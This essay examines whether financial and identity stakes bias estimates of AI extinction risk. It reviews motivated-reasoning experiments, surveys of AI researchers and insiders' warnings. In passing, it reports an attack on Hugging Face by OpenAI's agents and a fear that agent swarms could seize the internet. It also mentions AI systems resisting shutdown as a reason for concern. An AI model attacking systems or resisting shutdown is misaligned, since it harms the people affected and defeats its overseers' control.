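In *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021) tried to separate the effect of political identity from that of prior beliefs. In three studies of the usual design, they also measured what people already believed about the facts at issue. Political identity still affected how people judged the evidence after the researchers accounted for those beliefs, but the effect was no larger among better reasoners. The effect of prior beliefs,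 however, tended to grow with reasoning ability.

The evidence supports a narrower theory than the one that became popular. Worldviews do predict which dangers Americans worry about, and partisans in both parties read some evidence in a partisan way. Guay and Johnston found "little evidence" that conservatives are more prone to this than liberals, according to a re-examination of their study by Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues. But there is no good reason to think intelligent people are especially prone to defending their group. An AI researcher's mathematical ability doesn't protect against identity-protective cognition or give grounds for suspecting it, though it may make the researcher better at defending whatever they already believed.

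### Disliking the remedy

People may also reject a problem because they dislike the proposed solutions. Campbell and Kay (2014) named this *Solution Aversion*. In one of their experiments, Americans read a scientific forecast of how much temperatures would rise during the century. Some then read about regulatory remedies, such as a tax on emissions, and others about free-market remedies, such as new green technology. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the forecast when the remedy was regulatory, compared with 55% when it was free-market. The type of remedy made no difference among Democrats.

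Democrats do this too. In another experiment, supporters of gun control played down how common violent break-ins were when the proposed remedy was to loosen gun laws so that people could defend themselves.

The researchers assigned the remedies at random, so the two groups of Republicans should have started with the same beliefs about the climate, and differences in prior beliefs can't explain the 33-point gap. But participants may have judged the writer by the remedy. A Republican might think a writer who favours the market is more sensible in general, and therefore more likely to be right about temperatures. Some participants may also have used the question about the forecast to express their opinion of the tax.

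Solution aversion applies to AI more easily than the rest of the theory because it doesn't require a group with a settled position. The remedies people propose for AI catastrophe include pausing development, licensing developers and limiting access to chips. A libertarian programmer could dislike these remedies enough to doubt the danger itself. If so, the programmer's risk estimate should rise when the same warning comes with a more agreeable remedy, such as prizes for safety research.

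### Values and attitudes to AI

O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues applied Kahan's scales to AI in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2022). In spring 2021 they surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 students who had just finished a graduate course in AI at Georgia Tech. Almost all the students had worked in technical fields. Participants said whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether they supported using it, managing it carefully and having the government regulate it. They answered for AI in general and for several uses, including self-driving cars and autonomous weapons.

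Among the public, a statistical model that included people's values explained about 26% of the variation in how much they thought society would benefit from AI, compared with 11% when values had no direct role in the model. The difference overstates the importance of cultural identity, because the researchers counted aversion to risk and scepticism about technology as cultural values, alongside egalitarianism and individualism. They measured this scepticism with statements such as "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable", and it is unsurprising that people who agree with that also have doubts about AI.

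On Kahan's own two scales, individualists and egalitarians were both more favourable to AI. Individualists are more favourable to most technologies, but egalitarians are usually suspicious of new ones. The researchers suggest that egalitarians may have hoped automated decisions would be less biased than those of people in power. In 2021, at least, AI did not divide Americans the way nuclear power does.

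Political differences didn't follow the climate pattern either. Conservatives saw less benefit in AI than liberals did and were more hesitant about its use, although they were more supportive of predictive policing and autonomous weapons. They also wanted less government regulation of AI. Many conservatives thus seem to have disliked both AI and its regulation, whereas if solution aversion had been strong, the people most opposed to regulation should have been the least worried about AI.

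O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also examined whether motivated reasoning makes AI developers think well of their work, as Baum had suggested it might. On a five-point scale, the students rated AI's benefit to society 0.82 points higher than the public did. The gap for self-driving cars was 1.29 points. But the students rated recommendation systems, the software that chooses what people see online, 0.16 points lower than the public did, even though these systems make the industry a lot of money. The students were also younger, richer, more often male and less sceptical of technology than the public, all traits associated with support for AI. The researchers concluded that the evidence was mixed and that background might matter more than professional interest.

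That seems fair, but the comparison wasn't a strong test. Only about 12% of the students, or about 50 people, worked directly in AI, and few of them can have had a personal interest in the success of recommendation systems. The survey also asked about benefits and support, but someone can expect AI to be very useful and still think it has a 10% chance of killing everyone.

*Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* (Hemesath and Tepe, 2025) adapted the motivated numeracy experiment to AI. In two preregistered studies, 1,692 and 2,464 Germans saw tables comparing AI with the usual way of doing a job: issuing parking permits, driving a car or predicting which prisoners would reoffend. The table for cars reused the numbers from the skin cream problem. Self-driving cars had dangerous incidents less often, but conventional cars seem better at first sight because they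 had more safe test drives, 223 compared with 107. Other participants saw the numbers reversed, and a comparison group saw neutral labels such as "Automobile A".

People's feelings about AI had a large effect on their answers when the table mentioned AI, but none when its labels were neutral. In the parking study, people were about 20 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to answer correctly when the correct answer strongly suited their attitude to AI, and more than 20 points less likely when it strongly contradicted that attitude. The effect was similar in the study about self-driving cars. In the study about prisoners, attitudes mattered only when the correct answer was unwelcome.

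Views on regulation mattered much less. They had no clear effect for parking permits, and the apparent effect for cars is hard to trust because a slight trend also appeared in the comparison group. For predictions about prisoners, people were up to 15 points less likely to answer correctly when the correct answer went against their preferences on regulation. Hemesath and Tepe had planned to combine several questions about regulation, but the answers were too inconsistent to combine, so they used only one question. They also found no sign that education changed the size of the bias, although their samples were rather small for such comparisons. This agrees with the failed replications of motivated numeracy.

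These 20-point effects measure how many more people got a calculation right, so they can't be compared with the shifts in probability estimates in Thaler's and Islam's experiments. They may not even be evidence of motivation. People in the parking study were right only 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing, so many probably couldn't work out the answer. Someone who is stuck and thinks AI is unreliable may just guess that the humans did better, which would be confirmation bias rather than motivated reasoning. Either way, the findings are discouraging for anyone who hopes that publishing test results will settle arguments about AI.

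People can also underestimate AI because they are bad at imagining rapid growth. Suppose some measure of AI's ability doubles every year. After ten years it will be 1,024 times as high, but someone who expects it to keep rising by the first year's amount will predict only 11 times. Psychologists call this *exponential growth bias*. Nathan Meikle illustrates it by asking whether people would prefer a billion dollars or a penny doubled 64 times. The University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* gives the value of the pennies as more than $184 billion, but the correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

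In *Unaware and Unaccepting*, Meikle and Bonner studied motivated reasoning and the tendency to underestimate exponential growth in two experiments with several hundred Americans. People underestimated what AI would be able to do because they underestimated exponential growth. But they also resisted the unwelcome consequences of rapid progress, even when they had predicted the rate of growth themselves. Meikle's explanation is that most people don't want to live in a world where AI is smarter than humans, so they conclude that it won't happen.

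He may be right about some of them. A person can also reasonably accept that a technology is growing quickly but doubt that the growth will continue, or that faster computers will mean greater intelligence. A wish that nearly everyone shares can't explain why some people's estimates are so much lower than others'. Exponential growth bias could explain the difference if some people have more practice with growth curves. That bias has nothing to do with identity, and teaching people the arithmetic ought to reduce it.

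### Whether AI risk has become a badge

Kahan and colleagues stress that few factual questions become symbols of group identity. Americans don't split into political camps over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections or whether mobile phones harm people's health. On questions like these, people usually form beliefs that fit the evidence, and those who understand science best do so most reliably. Identity-protective cognition should therefore affect estimates of AI risk only if people treat opinions about AI as a sign of which side someone is on.

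Views on AI don't seem to have split along party lines among the American public. When the Pew Research Center asked in 2025 how people felt about the spread of AI in daily life, about half of both Republicans and Democrats said they were more concerned than excited. The question wasn't about extinction, but the parties divide over climate change on almost any wording. The German results are similar. Hemesath and Tepe note that earlier studies found little connection between whether people were on the left or right and their views on regulating AI, and they suggest that politicians may not yet have given voters a party line to follow.

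That could change quickly. The nanotechnology experiment suggests that people with opposing values can divide over an unfamiliar technology as soon as they learn about it, and party leaders could speed this up by taking opposite sides. The egalitarians who welcomed AI in 2021 may well think differently now, since they answered before the release of ChatGPT and the arguments that followed over jobs, data centres and the power of a few companies.

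In the technology industry, opinions about AI risk already signal group membership. Supporters of "effective accelerationism", a movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible, put "e/acc" after their names on social media. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen listed "existential risk" among the ideas he considers enemies of technology and life. Effective altruists also have a shared identity, and many work or socialise with people who take the danger very seriously. A member of either community who changed their mind could lose friends, invitations and perhaps a job.

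The e/acc and AI safety communities are small, but they include investors, founders and researchers with far more influence over AI than the average voter. Identity-protective cognition is harder to test in these communities than in political parties, because people join them largely for what they already think about AI, whereas most Republicans didn't join their party because of their views on the climate. This selection effect would produce a wide gap between the two communities' risk estimates even without identity-protective cognition. A clearer sign of identity-protective cognition would be if, after joining, members gave less weight to evidence unfavorable to their side than outsiders who had started with the same estimate.

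## What surveys of AI researchers show

If having a stake in AI lowers people's risk estimates, people who work for AI companies should on average be less worried than people who study AI at universities. The most direct comparison is in Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts. Most of the people he invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The respondents rated nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

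### Companies, universities and safety research

The table gives each group's average agreement with six of the statements, slightly shortened.

| Statement | Industry | Academia | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.50 | 3.09 | 2.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.71 |
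| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.71 | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 2.93 | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 1.86 | 2.29 | 2.14 |

People in industry were less worried than academics on the first three statements, as the hypothesis predicts, but more worried on the other three. An engineer who wants to feel good about a job in AI has as much reason to believe that AI can be reliably switched off as to believe that others exaggerate the danger, so a general bias in industry should affect both answers.

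The differences between industry and academia are also too small to mean much. Field gives the size of each group only as a percentage, but the averages are consistent with about 14 people in industry, 55 in academia and 7 in safety research. With 14 people, one person answering 1 instead of 5 would lower the industry average by 0.29, almost the whole gap on the first statement. The margin of error on that gap is about 0.7 points either way, so people in industry could be considerably less worried than academics or somewhat more worried.

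The safety researchers were much more worried than everyone else, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But people usually go into AI safety because they already think AI is dangerous, so the difference doesn't show that the job raises anyone's estimate of the risk. Most of the safety researchers also came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which funded the survey.

### Wanting AGI soon

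Field also asked when people should build AGI: never, eventually but not soon, soon, or as fast as possible. Respondents' answers were closely linked to whether they thought AGI could be controlled. Those who wanted AGI soon rated the statement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it rated it 1.8. This gap is far larger than any between industry and academia.

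Motivated reasoning could produce such a link. Someone who hopes AGI will cure diseases or make them rich has a motive to believe that people will be able to control it. Someone who hates the idea of machines replacing scientists has a motive to believe the opposite.

However, the link would also exist if nobody were biased. Suppose everyone would accept a risk of up to 5% and reads the evidence as fairly as they can. Those who estimate the risk at 2% will want AGI, and those who estimate it at 20% won't. Their beliefs about safety determine what they want, not the other way round. Since motivated reasoning and unbiased judgment would both produce the link, finding it is hardly evidence for either.

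To tell them apart, researchers would need something that makes a person want AGI more without giving them any information about whether it is safe. A serious illness might do this. A scientist who learns that she has an incurable disease has a new reason to want faster medical research, but has learned nothing about whether people could turn off a dangerous AI. If scientists in her position became more confident that people could, that would be good evidence of motivated reasoning. Becoming willing to accept more risk would not be enough, because they could do that without lowering their estimates of the risk.

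### Arguments many researchers don't know

Ignorance of the arguments is another possible explanation for low estimates, and Field found some support for it. He asked experts how well they knew four concepts from AI safety. One was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Of these experts, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Another was *scalable oversight*, methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among those who knew this concept well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

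Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. This may be true, but the correlations are mostly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, for instance, explains only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought catastrophic risks were overstated. The safety researchers alone could account for much of that correlation, since they know the terms and are much more worried than everyone else. People who find the danger plausible are also more likely to read about it.

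Ignorance can also result from selective search, since an engineer who would rather not hear that his work is dangerous may avoid reading arguments that it is. A survey that measures familiarity can't distinguish him from a colleague who has been too busy to read them.

The survey also included a small experiment. Field randomly assigned people one of four short readings, then had them rate the nine statements again. Three were warnings, written by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; the computer scientist Bill Joy; and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who forecasts very rapid progress in AI. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. People became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to rule out chance, and the warnings had much the same effect as the magazine article.

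If ignorance were the main reason for low estimates, one might expect people to change their minds more when they first meet the arguments. But the readings took less than five minutes, and only 87 people got past them, about 22 per reading. Field suggests that some people may have been defensive. One reader dismissed a passage as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", which could be defensiveness or fair criticism of a passage that offered little evidence.

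### What the larger surveys found

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has been surveying AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports its 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in six leading journals and conferences. When asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the typical (median) researcher answered 5%. The average was higher, at 16.2%, because some people gave very high figures.

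The typical researcher is less calm than LeCun and less alarmed than Yampolskiy. In the same survey, 68% thought that good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. These researchers' careers depend on AI, which may bias them, but many still admit to a serious danger and accept a risk that would be intolerable in almost any other industry.

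These overall figures combine people from universities and companies, so they don't show whether a company salary affects estimates. Seniority is a rough measure of professional stakes, and Grace and colleagues found that it had little effect on the probability people gave to extremely bad outcomes. Senior researchers have invested more of their lives in AI, which might lead them to give lower estimates. But they may also have secure jobs, which would make it easier for them to say something unwelcome.

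The changes over time are hard to interpret too. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The average fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, when ChatGPT made AI skills much more valuable. Financial incentives could explain that fall, but so could how much researchers learned about AI that year, and incentives don't explain why the median stayed the same.

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. Its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

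More recent evidence suggests that researchers have become more cautious as the financial stakes have grown. In 2023, 35% of those surveyed said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% chose faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in November 2026 in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys asked different questions, and a preference for slower progress is not a risk estimate. Still, if growing financial stakes were the main influence on researchers' opinions, researchers would probably have become less cautious.

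Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Karger and others that included people with no particular stake in AI. Participants estimated the probability that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. The median answer was 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk, though the second figure is rough because only 15 specialists took part. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. If low estimates came mainly from AI salaries, the superforecasters should have been more worried than the AI experts. But they may have known less about the technology, or the experts may have been unusually worried people who had sought out the subject.

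### The same worries in both sectors

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers around the world in summer 2024 to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, then sorted the 3,718 answers by hand. The most common worries were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). Only about 3% of the answers named existential risk, and another 4% concerned the difficulty of controlling AI or making it act on human values.

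*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by Karanam, the team member who sorted most of the answers, reports that about the same share of people named existential risk in academia and industry. This goes against the prediction that people in industry worry less. But only about 125 people, 3% of those who answered, named existential risk. If those who answered were like the whole sample, of whom 23% worked in industry or government, only about 30 of the 125 came from outside universities. With so few people, a moderate difference between the sectors could easily go unnoticed.

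The question also doesn't measure risk estimates. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still worry most about misinformation because it is already here, while one who puts the chance at 1% may worry most about extinction because it would be so much worse than anything else. So two groups could name existential risk equally often even if one thinks it much more likely.

Some answers did differ by employer. Researchers in companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and almost none of them named damage to the environment as their main worry. These differences fit the idea that people play down the harms of their own industry. But researchers in companies were also more likely to name hype (7% compared with 4%) and jobs (9% compared with 7%) as their main worry. This fits the idea less well, since companies profit from hype and sell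 products that may replace workers.

AI researchers as a group view AI much more favorably than the public does. Tech Brew (2025) reports that in the UCL survey, conducted by O'Donovan's team at University College London, 54% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks and 9% thought the reverse. In a national survey in Britain, 28% of the public thought the risks were greater. The Pew Research Center found a similar gap in the United States in 2025, where 76% of AI experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Experts have more to gain from AI, which could explain the gap, but so could their knowledge and selection effects.

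### Why company researchers may be more worried

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about AI systems that could take over the work of improving AI. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had left such companies. Twenty of the 25 considered such automation one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those who expressed little concern were mostly academics. Researchers at the companies said that colleagues often discussed the possibility of very rapid progress and that their leaders encouraged it.

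If salaries and shares simply made people less worried, one would expect the opposite. The interviews suggest several reasons. Some participants said that "deep believers" in powerful AI tend to leave universities for the leading companies, which is a selection effect. Company researchers had also watched AI improve from the inside. One recalled that past arguments that progress would stall had "just turned out to be false".

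Academics also have professional stakes. One participant said that a university researcher who talks about runaway AI progress risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another said that academics fear losing funding. Their scepticism may therefore be partly motivated, even though they own no AI shares. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies need investors and so have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do.

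A stake in an AI company may push people's estimates of AI risk both up and down. The shares are worth more if AI becomes extremely powerful, so an employee has a motive to believe that it will, but also a motive to believe that powerful AI will be safe. Suppose an academic sees a 30% chance that anyone will build an AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and a 30% chance of catastrophe if they do. A company researcher puts the first figure at 90% and the second at 10%. Both put the overall risk at 9%, so a survey that asked only for the total would show no difference between them, even if their wishes had biased them both.

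A survey needs separate questions about the two parts to detect such a bias. In one such question, AI Impacts asks respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and then to say how good or bad the result will be. Comparing company and university researchers' answers to that question would be a better test than comparing their overall estimates.

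O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar combination of hope and fear. About half of their respondents thought AGI was inevitable. These people were more likely than those who disagreed to want AI developed as quickly as possible, but also more likely to name existential risk or the control of AI as their main worry (5% compared with 1%). The two attitudes may belong to different people, since the vast majority of the group named some other worry. Even so, both seem to be more common among people who expect AI to be powerful.

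The interviews can't show how common any of these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 agreed to take part. They found ten of the participants through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. They also looked for people who disagreed with one another, which helps in collecting arguments but makes the sample unsuitable for estimating averages.

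### Who answers, and what they are asked

Most AI researchers ignore these surveys. Field had a response rate of about 10%. O'Donovan's team invited 99,516 people, of whom 5,318 finished the survey, or about 5%. (They report a rate of 7.6%, which also counts people who started the survey but didn't finish it.)

A survey with a low response rate can still compare sectors fairly if the people who answer are like those who don't, but the comparison will be biased if worried people in one sector are less willing to answer than worried people in another. Suppose that 10% of researchers in both academia and companies are very worried, and that 5% of each group responds, except that very worried company researchers respond at half that rate because they fear for their jobs. The survey would then find that 10% of academics but only about 5% of company researchers are very worried. This gap would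 look like evidence of motivated reasoning, even though the two groups hold the same views.

The bias can also go the other way. Field points out that people interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer his survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an idea of how much such self-selection can matter. Before a public event at Harvard about AI risk, attendees answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Their median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers. If it was 50%, the odds were 19 times higher. The Harvard survey took place more than two years later and worded the question slightly differently, but much of the gap is probably because people who spend an evening hearing about AI risk are already worried about it. By comparison, Islam's café vouchers changed the odds by a factor of only about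 1.2.

Grace and colleagues checked the AI Impacts survey for nonresponse bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the characteristics they could check, but the risk estimates of researchers who didn't respond are unknown.

The wording of a question also affects the answers. AI Impacts randomly assigned its respondents different versions of a question about extinction. Respondents who estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar disaster for any reason gave a median answer of 5%. Those who estimated the chance of such a disaster caused by human inability to control AI gave a median of 10%. The second kind of disaster is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine. Changing the wording roughly doubled the median estimate,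 a larger effect than most experiments on motivated reasoning have found. Anyone who compares company researchers in one survey with academics in another could easily mistake a difference in wording for a difference in belief.

Critics think the whole survey encourages high answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts has received money from backers of effective altruism, and that some researchers suspect this influenced how it framed its questions. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it asked about extinction in four ways and got similar answers each time. That is a good defence against the charge that one badly worded question produced the result, but a weaker one against the charge that asking people for a probability of extinction makes them take the idea more seriously than they otherwise would. The UCL survey avoids this problem by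 letting people raise the subject themselves, but it can't measure how likely they think extinction is.

### Silence about safety

Even a perfect sample would be misleading if people hid their opinions. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% said they feared losing shares in their company. The poll comes from Movchan Agency, a firm that published it on its own blog.

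The 82% figure is less alarming than it sounds because it covers concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so it would include someone who kept quiet about a chatbot that gets dates wrong. The poll also found that 72% would support a pause in developing AI's capabilities. That is well above the "more than half" who favour slowing or stopping in the survey that Sandle describes, so the agency may have reached unusually worried people or asked a more leading question. The poll is reasonable evidence that some AI workers hide their concerns to protect their money and careers, but it doesn't reliably show how many do.

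This evidence also concerns what people say, not what they believe. A worried worker who stays silent to protect her shares has not convinced herself that the risk is low. If many workers do the same, staff at AI companies will seem less worried than they are, partly because of strategic misstatement.

Silence may still affect beliefs over time. If nobody raises concerns in meetings, new employees may conclude that their experienced colleagues see no danger. The silent workers may also come to believe this themselves, as the debaters in Schwardmann and colleagues' study came to believe the side they had to argue for. The poll can't show whether this happens, because respondents answered it only once.

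People who hide their concerns from colleagues may also hide them in surveys. AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees, has designed a survey to reduce this problem. It doesn't record IP addresses or require people to name their employer, and it lets them skip any question. Coventry University's ethics board approved it.

### A study that could settle it

None of these surveys follows the same people as their stakes change. A better study would ask people for their risk estimates before they apply to AI companies and again after some of them have been hired. Suppose it produced these average results:

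| Applicants | Before applying | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Hired | 8% | 6% |
| Narrowly rejected | 10% | 11% |

A survey conducted only in the second year would show a gap of 5 percentage points. But 2 of those points existed before anyone started work, so they come from selection, and only the other 3 could be an effect of the job.

Even those 3 points might not come from motivated reasoning. New employees see unpublished research and learn from colleagues, which could give them good reasons to change their minds. Rejected applicants may sour on the industry and start to see it as more dangerous, which would also widen the gap.

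Researchers could separate the effect of money from the effect of information by comparing how teammates' estimates of AI risk change when their company's value suddenly rises. Two engineers on the same team see the same test results, but one may own ten times as many shares because she joined two years earlier. If the company's value doubles, she gains far more than her colleague, though both learn the same thing from the news. If people with many shares consistently became less worried than teammates with few, a difference in information would be an unlikely explanation.

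Researchers could also assign the stakes themselves by giving randomly chosen students a few hundred dollars of shares in AI companies and giving other students shares of the same value in, say, supermarkets. A few months later, they could ask both groups about the risks of AI. The stake would be tiny compared with a founder's, but the random choice would rule out selection. Students with AI shares might read more news about AI, so the researchers would also need to track how much of it each group read.

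A study that surveys the same people twice also needs far fewer participants. Suppose that a stake divides a person's odds by 1.2, as Islam's vouchers did, and that people's odds typically differ from the middle of their group by a factor of about 4.5. A single survey would then need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If each person's odds typically shift by a factor of about 1.6 between two surveys for reasons unrelated to the stake, a study that measured each person's change would need about 120 in each group. Field's 14 people in industry were too few to reveal an effect of this size.

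Part of what such a study needs already exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and skilled forecasters who make predictions about AI every month. If its organisers regularly asked for estimates of catastrophic risk and recorded when members changed employers or acquired shares, they could see whether the estimates changed afterwards. They could also let a random half of the members answer anonymously, to check whether a fall in someone's stated estimate reflected a real change of mind.

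## Whether a motive discredits a risk estimate

In autumn 2026, some executives and engineers at the leading AI companies were among the most alarmed people in the debate over AI risk. If having a stake in AI blinded people to its dangers, they would have been the calmest. Critics replied that alarm can be profitable too. Each side was explaining the other's beliefs by what the other stood to gain, and it isn't obvious what such an explanation proves, even when it is correct.

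### Warnings from inside the companies

Few people have more to gain from AI than Dario Amodei. His company, Anthropic, went public in November 2026 and ended its first day of trading worth about $1.76 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Yet two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

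Amodei also has personal reasons to want AI soon. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived a cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. Both his money and these experiences gave him a motive to play down the danger.

On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the technology blogger paddo (2026), reports that Anthropic's alignment lead put the chance of extinction this decade at over 10%, and that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more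 than he disagreed.

Coxon gave up money to leave. He told Mills (2026), in the September Axios report *Scoop*, that he had quit after four months, two months before he would have gained full rights to his Anthropic shares. He still had shares in OpenAI. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he similarly risked $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company, according to Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

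In November, Mills (2026), in another *Scoop* for Axios, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Researchers told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. NASA's engineers and managers disagreed in a similar way before the Challenger accident. Mills's article doesn't show how common these views are, because a reporter looking for worried staff will find them.

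These cases show that a large stake doesn't always make people calm. They don't rule out a bias as small as the one in Islam's café experiment, which would only slightly reduce an alarmed person's alarm.

### How a warning could pay

A company can profit in several ways from saying that its own product could kill everyone. The warning is a form of advertising, since an AI capable of wiping out humanity must also be capable of routine office work. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, points out that both companies were warning the public just when they needed money from investors. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the reporter that talk of extinction also draws attention away from present dangers, such as military AI systems that help to kill people.

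Warnings can also lead to rules that hurt a company's rivals more than the company itself. Economists call it *regulatory capture* when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. If new safety rules cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would lose 0.1% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would lose half. The larger company might well welcome the rules.

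Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, applies this argument to Amodei, who wants the government to require every developer to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf says Amodei's proposals "all benefit Anthropic". A 2025 paper in *AI & Society*, summarised by the Longterm Wiki, argues that AI safety rules are particularly vulnerable to capture. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) makes the related free-market complaint that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. That may be a good argument against some remedies, but it doesn't bear on whether superintelligence is dangerous.

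Safety organisations have stakes too. A charity that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe would struggle to raise money if its staff decided that one was very unlikely. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, calls these organisations the "Doomer Industrial Complex". *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) is a satire on the same point. It imagines a world that ignores aviation experts and spends its drone safety budget on researchers who worry about superintelligent dogs growing thumbs and flying drones into humans, and who all think the danger is high.

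The joke describes a selection effect. If funders pay only people who already believe in a danger, those people will agree with one another whatever the evidence, even if none of them is lying or fooling themselves. So their agreement is weak evidence of the danger, though their arguments may still be good. The two industries also overlap. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers helped the three leading companies push towards AGI "under the banner of safety", so a career in safety may depend on AI's progress as well as on its danger.

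People who make these accusations often have stakes too. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts that attacked safety advocates after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the AI industry, to political groups it funds or to the White House. Johnston concludes that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". However, some accounts had no known ties to the industry. Johnston also picked the accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so his analysis can't show how many sceptics have something to gain.

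### Alexander's replies

Alexander considers the stories about corporate plots "clearly false". He argues that experts with no ties to large AI companies are just as worried as those who work for them. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, whose respondents were mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. He also cites Hinton and Bengio, who became campaigners in 2023. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and isn't worried, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the warnings were a sales pitch.

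Hinton is an awkward example because he worked for Google until he resigned to speak out. Outsiders don't all agree either, since the superforecasters in Karger's study gave far lower estimates than AI experts did. The reply still works against the claim that companies invented the danger, but less well against the claim that they exploit it. A company that sells burglar alarms may exaggerate how common burglaries are, even in a town where the police also worry about them.

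His other main reply is that the leaders who now warn about AI were worried before they had companies. Amodei took part in a debate about superintelligence and strategy in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told a podcast that he worked mainly on safety and hoped developers could cooperate instead of racing.

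This is much better evidence, because Anthropic's share price can't have caused a belief that Amodei held eight years before the company existed. But what suits Anthropic could still affect when he speaks and which remedies he chose. It is also weak evidence about other executives. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* article in which an adviser Amodei had hired proposed a way to avoid an arms race. The adviser recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

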